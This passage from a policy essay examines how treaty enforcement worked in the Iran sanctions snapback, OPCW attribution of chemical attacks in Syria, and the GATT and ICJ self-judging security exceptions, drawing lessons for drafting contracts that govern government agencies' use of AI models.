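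Similar disputes over standing could easily arise with AI contracts. If a vendor's filters had wrongly blocked lawful requests, the agency could argue that the vendor broke the contract first and so lost its right to suspend service. A developer that supplies the model through a contractor such as Palantir might not count as a party. Parties could avoid some of these disputes by specifying in the contract who may give notice and whether an earlier breach takes that right away.

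### The Europeans succeed in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025, less than two months before resolution 2231 was due to expire, they notified the UN Security Council of Iran's significant non-performance. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, and Iran had enriched a large stock of uranium to 60%, so it could not plausibly deny that it had passed the limits. It said it was entitled to do so because other parties to the deal had not kept their promises.

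South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put the required draft to a vote on the 19th. The United Nations record shows four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and two abstentions, including South Korea's. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal and resolution 2231 for six months failed by the same count, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. According to the governments that had voted against the drafts, the sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

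Iran had already rejected the process as "lacking any legal or logical justification" (Mishra, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*). Russia and its allies argued that the Europeans had also failed to meet their obligations under the deal (The National, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). That argument had some basis, since in 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift, citing Iran's own breaches.

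But this objection is weaker than the one in 2020. The Europeans had not left the deal, and they had kept their remaining sanctions in response to Iranian violations that were already large. If any earlier lapse took away a country's right to complain, hardly anyone could have used snapback after a few years of mutual accusations. The Council also responded differently. In 2020 thirteen members denied that the United States could start the process, but in 2025 the Council's president proposed the draft as the resolution required, and only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted.

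### Are the sanctions in force?

The United States and the Europeans hold that the old UN sanctions came back on 27 September 2025 and have no end date. Iran, Russia and China hold that the snapback notification was void, so the UN measures expired on 18 October 2025 as resolution 2231 had scheduled. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the clause that ended the resolution's provisions ten years after the deal's adoption day, which was 18 October 2015. Each position is consistent if its answer on standing is accepted, and no court has ruled on that question.

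The IAEA Board's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), cites obligations from the restored sanctions resolutions, including a duty to suspend all enrichment. A majority of the Board thus in effect adopted a contested reading of the UN Security Council's decisions. The resolution gives the agency's staff a mandate to work from but does not oblige Russia or China to agree with that reading. The same month, France, Britain, the United States and five other countries called on all UN members to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

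UN enforcement has stalled. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed reviving the Security Council's sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Days later they vetoed an American proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring the sanctions (Gulf News, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring. The Board's report of 9 September has reached the same divided Council, where Russia and China, which let the Council act in 2006, could veto any new penalty.

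On 7 December 2026 the Council met again on Iran's nuclear programme, over Russian and Chinese objections. Afterwards Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, told reporters that the meeting had no legal basis and that the Secretary-General had no authority even to submit a report, according to *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran says it would accept inspections again as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but indirect talks with the United States in September did not produce one.

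An analyst quoted by The National suggested that the disagreement might have one benefit, because Iran has less reason to retaliate by leaving the NPT as long as it can say that the sanctions never returned. But the sanctions' effect now depends on which governments recognise them. American and European companies face their own governments' sanctions in any case, while a Chinese oil buyer may see no UN obligation.

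Snapback removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from most of what the UN needs to do afterwards, such as hiring experts to find out who is breaking the sanctions. A clause that automatically ended an agency's right to use a model for certain searches would have the same weakness if the model ran on the agency's own network, because the agency's staff would have to switch it off. If they thought the vendor's notice was invalid, they would probably leave it running.

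## Chemical weapons in Syria: who may name the violator

In Syria's civil war, unlike when inspectors found undeclared uranium in Iran, proof of a violation did not identify the violator: chlorine or sarin could have been released by the government or its opponents. Governments therefore treated attribution, or naming who committed a violation, as a separate power from establishing that one had occurred. From 2014 they let international inspectors look for evidence of chemical attacks, but they argued for years over whether to let anyone name the attacker.

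An AI contract could raise the same problem. Suppose several agencies and contractors share a platform, and its log shows that someone ran the search of phone records after the protest. The vendor would still have to find out who was using the account before it could accuse anyone of breaking the limit.

### Inspectors who could not assign blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, keeping and using these weapons. All member states meet in a Conference, usually once a year. A 41-member Executive Council handles most business between meetings, and a Director-General leads the inspectors and other staff. Syria joined in 2013, after a gas attack killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus.

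In April 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports of new chlorine attacks, and Syria agreed to it. The mission interviewed witnesses and had laboratories analyse samples. But as UN News explains, the OPCW could at that time say only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. The Syrian government would probably have been less willing to accept a mission with the power to blame it.

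In August 2015, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators under a three-member panel. Once the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed an attack, the new team was to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments behind it. The team blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks on Talmenes in 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

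### Khan Shaykhun and the vetoes

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism reported on 26 October that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible. Its experts thought an aerial bomb had made the crater at the site, and the sarin contained impurities that matched ingredients from Syria's stockpile.

Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft supposedly flew. The panel itself had also disclosed that, according to hospital records, 57 patients were admitted before the attack. It thought this might reflect poor record-keeping or an attempt at staging, but did not think it undermined the other evidence. The chemical match is hard to explain away, though a visit to the site would have strengthened the case.

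Russia had already vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate two days before the report came out, saying that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed two more renewals afterward, and the mandate ended in November.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the mandate for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew it for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
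| 17 November 2017 | Renew it for 30 days (Japan) | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 April 2018 | Create a new investigative body (United States) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia and Bolivia cast the votes against each time. In April 2018 Russia proposed its own version of a new body, which would have gathered evidence but left the Security Council to decide who was responsible. Russia could then have vetoed any conclusion it disliked. The proposal failed with only six votes in favor.

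### The members' vote of June 2018

Britain took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no member has a veto and substantive decisions need two-thirds of the yes and no votes. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed but the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported on. According to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), 152 states attended, the most ever. The research institute SIPRI records that Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and that none received more than 23 votes.

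Russia rejected the result at once. In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), published by its embassy in Nepal, it argued that the Conference had no right to evaluate the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Conference had neither created nor supervised. Russia also argued that the convention gives the staff no power to assign blame, that this power belongs to the Security Council, and that only an amendment could change that. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so if Russia was right, Syria alone could have blocked attribution.

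Supporters answered that the convention makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. They could also point to an annex on investigations of alleged use, which requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify where the weapons came from. The 2018 decision draws on this requirement and requires staff to report "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The annex is good authority for gathering and publishing such evidence, but weaker authority for a permanent team that names military units and their commanders, which the drafters do not seem to have had in mind.

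Nobody settled the legal question, so each side acted on its own reading. In November 2018 the members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that funded the new team. In 2022 Russia still maintained that the decision was beyond the Conference's powers (*ultra vires*), so the treaty's duty to cooperate with the staff did not apply to the team's requests.

### How the team identifies an attacker

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. To name a perpetrator, it needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that they carried out the attack. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding, but it is lower than the one a criminal court requires. The team cannot convict anyone or declare that a state has broken the convention. The Fact-Finding Mission establishes that an attack happened, the team identifies who did it, and the member states decide whether this is non-compliance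 and how to respond.

The team's report on the town of Kafr Zeita, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, shows the method well. A yellow gas cylinder landed there on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 people. The investigators began with several possible explanations, including that the government's opponents had planted a used cylinder. They then tried to eliminate them:

1. Laboratories found traces that only chlorine gas would leave, concentrated near the cylinder's neck. A remnant of its brass valve was still red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours later. Chlorine produces this colour, which soon fades, so the cylinder was not left over from an old attack.
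2. A ballistics expert calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres a second, too fast for anyone to have dropped it from a nearby height.
3. More than 40,000 computer simulations left two possibilities, a helicopter at several hundred metres or a low, fast aeroplane. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The cylinder's size pointed to one type, the Mi-8/17.
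4. Thirteen airfields were within range. Opposition forces, who had no aircraft, held six of them, and Aleppo's airport was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five people whose job was to watch for aircraft, identified Hama.

The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama, under the control of an elite army unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder. But flight records that Syria's new government supplied in 2025 show no matching take-off. The team's experts replied that Syrian crews might leave a chemical mission out of the official records. This is plausible, but it means the records could hardly have counted against the conclusion, even though they could have supported it. The team also could not establish who had given the order.

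Al-Bab (2020) quotes the findings of the team's first report, and Al-Monitor (2021) summarises its second. The team has blamed the Syrian air force in four of its five reports so far.

| Published | Attack | Attacker named | People harmed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 (sarin, chlorine, sarin) | Syrian air force | At least 106 | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | 12 | 3 years |
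| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | 43 killed, dozens more affected | Nearly 5 years |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 (mustard agent) | Islamic State | 11 | Over 8 years |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | 35 | Over 9 years |

### Syria loses its vote

In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to act on the Ltamenah report. The decision, which needed 28 votes, gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

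On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. According to the Oman Observer, 87 countries voted in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstaining. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, notes that the members had never before used the convention's power to impose sanctions, and that yes votes outnumbered no votes in every region. The penalty was mild in practice because Syria had already been on the losing side when the members voted.

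### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, people in the city of Douma found two yellow gas cylinders. One was on the roof of a building where dozens of people lay dead, and the other was in a second building, on a bed under a hole in the ceiling. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the buildings. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack.

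The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) points out that the mission established only that an attack had occurred.

Leaked documents then showed that some of the organisation's experts disagreed. Ian Henderson, an inspector who had examined the cylinders, wrote in an engineering assessment that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, who had helped draft the mission's first report, complained in an internal email that editors had misrepresented the evidence. Transcend Media Service's *'Highly Protected'*, an article that takes the dissenters' side, adds that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death,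 and that the final report's timeline left out the meeting with them.

Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü as Director-General, commissioned an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 he said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, and Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. In his view, the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their opinions. Their defenders reply that Henderson had visited the site, and that the inquiry dealt more with the men's conduct than with their arguments.

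Arias had earlier given another reason for leaving out Henderson's assessment, that it concerned attribution and so fell outside the mission's mandate. Establishing the facts was hard to separate from naming the attacker in this case, because only the government and its allies had helicopters. A finding that a cylinder fell from the sky would strongly suggest that one of them dropped it.

The Investigation and Identification Team could address directly who was responsible. In its Douma report, the OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces had dropped both cylinders. Laboratories had found tetrachlorophenol in concrete below the roof cylinder. Chlorine gas at high concentration can produce this compound, but household bleach is not known to, and a pesticide containing it would have left another chemical that the laboratories did not find. Levels of chlorinated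 compounds also fell with distance from the cylinder, a pattern that would be very difficult to fake. The team simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned drop tests. Its flight data showed at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters over the city at about the time of the attack.

A toxicologist new to the case judged the symptoms consistent with a sudden, very large dose of chlorine. The report also suggests that some of the dead had left the basement where they were sheltering because people had learned to climb to higher floors in a gas attack, which in this case took them towards the source.

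This evidence makes staging very unlikely, even though Syria refused the team access to the buildings and reported in 2021 that the two cylinders no longer existed. The dissenters' complaint about procedure is stronger. According to Transcend Media Service, the OPCW has never explained why it left out the first toxicologists' opinion, and the new toxicologist is anonymous. An AI company that finds a violation could avoid a similar argument by publishing its experts' disagreements with its finding, as far as secrecy allows.

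### After Assad

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fled the country on 8 December 2024. Two months later a member of the Investigation and Identification Team entered Syria for the first time, with Arias's delegation, and the new government promised full access.

Inspectors soon confirmed that the old government had hidden a good deal. OPCW's May report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), lists 26 sites that Syria had declared and more than 100 others that may have been involved. Inspectors had visited over 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, notes that some of the rockets resemble those used in the 2013 attack near Damascus. In the summer, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their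 supervision in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

These discoveries show that Syria's declarations were false, as OPCW staff had suspected for a decade. They reveal less about who ordered particular attacks. The National (2026) reports that Syrian investigators are pursuing suspects including several former major generals, and the inspectors have collected dozens of boxes of documents that may help. Inspectors now have access, but in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders were found to have disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The new government also has its own reasons to want Assad's officers blamed.

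The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. According to DW, 67 countries sponsored the decision, which the Council adopted by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances". The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of it first, and as of May it had not completed any. The members had changed that condition in November 2025 to let the Council take partial progress into account. This was a reasonable way to treat a new government that was cooperating, but it also shows that the states which impose a penalty can change the terms for lifting it.

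### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention has a much stronger tool than any of these investigations. Under Article IX, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. This default favours the accuser, as it did when sanctions on Iran returned. Inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and must get some access to the site within 108 hours of arriving.

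No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused each other of violations. Several reasons seem plausible. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the four or five days before inspectors gain access may be long enough to move a small stock of chemicals. An inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state look innocent, and might provoke a demand to inspect the accuser's own laboratories. In Syria, inspectors would also have needed the government's protection during the war, and the OPCW was relying on the government's cooperation to destroy the declared stockpile. A first request will also look more hostile the longer members go without making one.

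A contract could give an AI vendor a similar right to send a cleared inspector to read an agency's logs at short notice. Routine inspections, perhaps of randomly chosen logs, would be better because nobody would have to make an accusation to start one. The convention's protections for secrets would also need changing. They let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which may be acceptable in a chemical plant but would defeat an inspection of how someone used a model.

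### What survived the veto

Attribution continued because Russia's veto applied only in the Security Council. The OPCW had its own treaty, budget and staff, and its members could outvote Russia. Much of the evidence was also outside Syria's control. The OPCW had held the Kafr Zeita cylinder since April 2017, many witnesses had left the country, and satellite companies had photographed the airbases. In much the same way, an outside panel could name an agency that misused an AI model, but only if someone had already copied the logs to a place the agency did not control.

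The votes could not make Assad's government open a site, hand over a document or give up a weapon. The team's reports went to the Security Council, where Russia could still block any punishment, and to a UN body that prepares evidence for courts. Those courts would first need a suspect in custody. The team had asked for access to Syria since 2019 and got it only after rebels overthrew Assad's government.

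## The trade-law security exception: a government judges its own necessity

In the dispute over Syria, Russia argued that the OPCW had no power to assign blame. In trade law, Russia and the United States have gone further, arguing that a treaty lets each government decide for itself whether it has a valid excuse for breaking the rules. Their argument depends on a self-judging clause, a provision that makes one party's own opinion the test.

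The clause is in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. GATT limits tariffs and generally forbids members from favouring one trading partner over another. Under Article XXI(b), a member may break these rules by taking an action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

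On one reading of the security exception, the government alone decides whether it applies, and a WTO panel (usually three experts, who hear a dispute first) can only record that the government relied on it. On the other reading, the government decides what is necessary, but the panel may check whether there was a war or emergency and whether the government is acting in good faith.

The American case for the first reading starts from grammar. In its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021), the Office of the US Trade Representative argues that "which it considers" refers to the member's belief, not to a fact others can dispute. It adds that the French and Spanish texts use verb forms that suit a belief. This is convincing about the word "necessary" but less so about whether a war is going on, which people can establish without asking the government concerned.

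### The road from Ukraine to Kazakhstan

The WTO's *Russia* (2019), a dispute over road and rail transit, was the first panel ruling on the exception. In 2014 Ukraine's government changed, Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. The new government also chose closer economic ties with the European Union over joining a Russian-led customs union. On 1 January 2016, the day Ukraine and the EU began applying their free trade deal, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the shared border. The goods had to go through Belarus instead, with identification seals and registration cards. In July, Russia banned the transit of many goods altogether. The ban allowed for exemptions, but Ukraine said Russia had never granted one.

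Ukraine complained to the WTO that September. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction and should only note that Russia had relied on Article XXI. It did not try to show that its restrictions complied with the trade rules. The United States, a third party in the case, had imposed sanctions on Russia over the same conflict but agreed that the panel should not review Russia's claim. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction in a formal sense but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal standard existed for judging a country's view of its own security. Australia and Brazil, among others, thought the panel could review at least part of the claim.

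The panel divided the decision as follows:

1. It first asked who decides whether one of the listed conditions holds. It acknowledged that the wording alone could support Russia's reading. But the conditions are there to limit a government's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the government also judged whether it had met them. The panel therefore had to decide this itself.
2. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation in Ukraine as involving armed conflict, so there was an emergency, and the panel did not need to say who had caused it.
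3. It compared dates and found that Russia had adopted every restriction during the emergency.
4. It left Russia to define its own essential security interests, but in good faith and in enough detail to show that they were genuine. The less an emergency resembles a war, the more a government has to explain.
5. It asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly think Russia had adopted them to protect those interests. They were not.
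6. It left the question of whether the restrictions were necessary entirely to Russia.

Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its claim. Neither side appealed, and according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

The fourth and fifth steps were easy to meet. Russia described the emergency mainly through a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour had lost control of its border. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory". Ukraine argued that the restrictions were retaliation for its deal with the EU, and the panel agreed that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to that deal.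 But it reasoned that Ukraine's turn towards the EU was connected to the conflict. A government with both a commercial motive and a war on its border would probably pass this test most of the time.

A government's use of the exception can still fail. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari company's sports channels. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and relied on a similarly worded exception. The panel accepted that there was an emergency but found no plausible link between it and letting the piracy continue.

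### What the drafters wanted in 1947

The panel in the Russian case also looked at how the United States had come to propose the exception, relying on a historian's study of the American delegation's internal minutes. The War Department's representative wanted each country to have the power to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared that governments would abuse this power, and one said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" (the planned trade charter from which GATT took the text). The opponents won the vote. Seventy years later, the United States defended a position close to the one its delegation had rejected.

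The public record is less clear. When Australia asked whether the usual dispute procedures would apply to the exception, the American delegate said they would. But he also said that nobody could claim that a country acting under the exception "was violating the Charter", though a country harmed by the action could seek redress. His answer supports Ukraine's right to bring a complaint more strongly than it supports a panel's power to find a violation.

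### Steel, aluminium and an appeal nobody could hear

In 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium, using a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. In *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*, Raja (2022) reports that China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a WTO case, and that the same three people sat on all four panels. On 9 December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States.

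The panels again rejected the claim that the exception was wholly self-judging. Kobayashi (小林), in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a study on the Japanese trade ministry's website, explains that they required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel did not find that the tariffs met the listed condition of being "taken in time of war or other emergency", and the US government's opinion about necessity could not satisfy that condition. The panel therefore did not need to ask whether the tariffs were necessary or whether the security claim was sincere.

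The United States rejected the rulings the same day. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative, said the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to security threats, according to Third World Network. The next month the United States appealed. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, and no one could hear this appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members for each case. Filling a seat requires consensus, so any country can block it. The United States had been blocking appointments since 2017, and by 11 December 2019 too few members were left to hear a case.

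In this way the United States made its own view of its security prevail in practice, after failing to do so by argument. It did not have to change the treaty or the Appellate Body's powers, just as the White House did not change the privacy board's powers when it removed the members needed for a quorum.

The blockade has continued under both parties. By October 2025, 130 members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had blocked it 91 times (Knolle (2025), *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*). In February 2026, the United States blocked the proposal again and, at the same meeting, appealed another ruling to the empty body, this time over clean-energy tax credits (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It blocked the proposal for the hundredth time in September 2026 (Law360,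 *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The United States had also raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% for most countries in June 2025.

American officials say they have broader objections to the system. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) refers to "fundamental concerns" that other members have not addressed. The dates partly support this, since the Appellate Body stopped working three years before the steel rulings, which therefore cannot have caused the blockade. Alan Sykes, writing in Freedom Frequency's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System*, agrees that the United States "scuttled" the system but says the WTO's problems go well beyond American conduct. He thinks the older GATT arrangements, which relied more on diplomacy, look more robust in hindsight. Until 1989 a country could block the creation of a panel to hear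 a complaint against it. Even so, governments mostly reserved the security exception for armed conflicts and serious crises. Perhaps they were more restrained because nobody could give them a favourable ruling to rely on, but few may yet have thought of using the exception for steel.

WTO panels still issue rulings. In December 2023 one ruled against Türkiye's retaliation for the American tariffs, and the United States said it was "pleased", according to Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023). This was not strictly inconsistent with the American view that each government judges its own security needs, because Türkiye had not defended its retaliation on security grounds. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on other American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding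 additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil won, the United States could again appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The EU, China and dozens of other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined them.

An agency could block a finding about an AI model in the same way if the contract required its consent to each arbitrator. The contract could instead let an outside institution appoint the arbitrator after a few days. It could also keep the first ruling in force during any appeal.

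### A refusal without reasons

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also reviewed a government's use of a self-judging clause in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008). In November 2004, Djibouti asked France for its investigation file on the death in Djibouti of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. A 1986 treaty allowed France to refuse if it "considers" that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents, but the French ambassador told Djibouti only that "we are not in a position to comply".

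The International Court of Justice (2008) accepted that France had "a very considerable discretion" but held that France had to use it in good faith. The court checked that the right official had decided under French law and that her reasons were among those the treaty allowed. Her decision did not explain why France had not sent part of the file with the secrets removed. France said during the case that secret intelligence ran through the whole file, and the judges accepted this without seeing the file. Such checks can catch a decision made by the wrong person or for an openly improper reason, but an official who invents a proper reason and keeps the evidence secret will usually go undetected.

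France lost on a narrower point, the treaty's requirement that a country give reasons for any refusal. Djibouti had learned France's reasons only through the litigation. The court added that citing the clause would not have been enough, and that "some brief further explanation" might have helped Djibouti change its request to avoid the problem. France's failure to explain did not cancel its right to refuse, so Djibouti got a declaration that France had broken the duty to give reasons but did not get the file.

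### "Necessary", "which it considers necessary" and "as appropriate"

Small differences in wording can decide how much an outsider may review. US treaties with Nicaragua and Iran had security exceptions for "necessary" measures, without the words "which it considers". The International Court of Justice judged necessity for itself in a case under each treaty, in 1986 and 2003. It found both times that the American actions had not been necessary, although it dismissed Iran's claim on another ground. In the Nicaraguan case, it contrasted the treaty's wording with GATT's.

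In its 2026 talks with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted a vaguer phrase, "as appropriate". According to Emil Michael's account, as relayed by thezvi, the department would promise human oversight and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system…as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw a loophole. If the department judged an override inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might use it, the promise would no longer require one. Late in the talks, the department was willing to drop at least most uses of the phrase.

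| Wording | Who judges the need | What an outsider can review |
|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | The outsider | Whether the action was needed, including whether a milder one would have worked |
| "which it considers necessary" | The party acting | Whether it acted in good faith, and whether the action has a plausible link to the stated purpose |
| "which it considers necessary", in a listed situation | The party acting | The same, and whether the situation existed |
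| "as appropriate" | Not stated, but in practice the party acting | Perhaps whether the decision was reasonable, with little to measure it against |

The phrase "as appropriate" might leave more room for review than "which it considers necessary", because it does not mention anyone's opinion. A court could ask what a reasonable department would have thought appropriate. But Article XXI names a purpose and lists situations, and the steel panels could decide their cases using that list. The department's phrase does neither, and it qualifies the promise itself, so a court might find that there was no firm promise to break. The department's worry about an enemy using the override is sensible, but the contract could have named that exception, and an engineer could then have checked whether the danger was real.

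The same choice would affect the search of phone records after the protest. If the contract allowed such searches only where "necessary" to prevent violence, an arbitrator could ask why the agency needed the home addresses of four thousand people to find one person with a firebomb. If the exception covered searches the agency "considers necessary", the firebomb would probably be enough to justify the search, because the link is plausible. The agency would lose only if there had been no violence, or if an internal message showed that its real aim was to identify the organisers. If the agency could search "as appropriate", the arbitrator would have little basis for questioning the search.

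A vendor that cannot get an exception limited to what is "necessary" could ask for one that applies only under a listed condition outsiders can check, such as a declared emergency. It could also ask for written reasons within a day or two of each search. The contract should also say that the exception does not apply if the agency gives no reasons, because the treaty between France and Djibouti had no such term and France kept its right to refuse.
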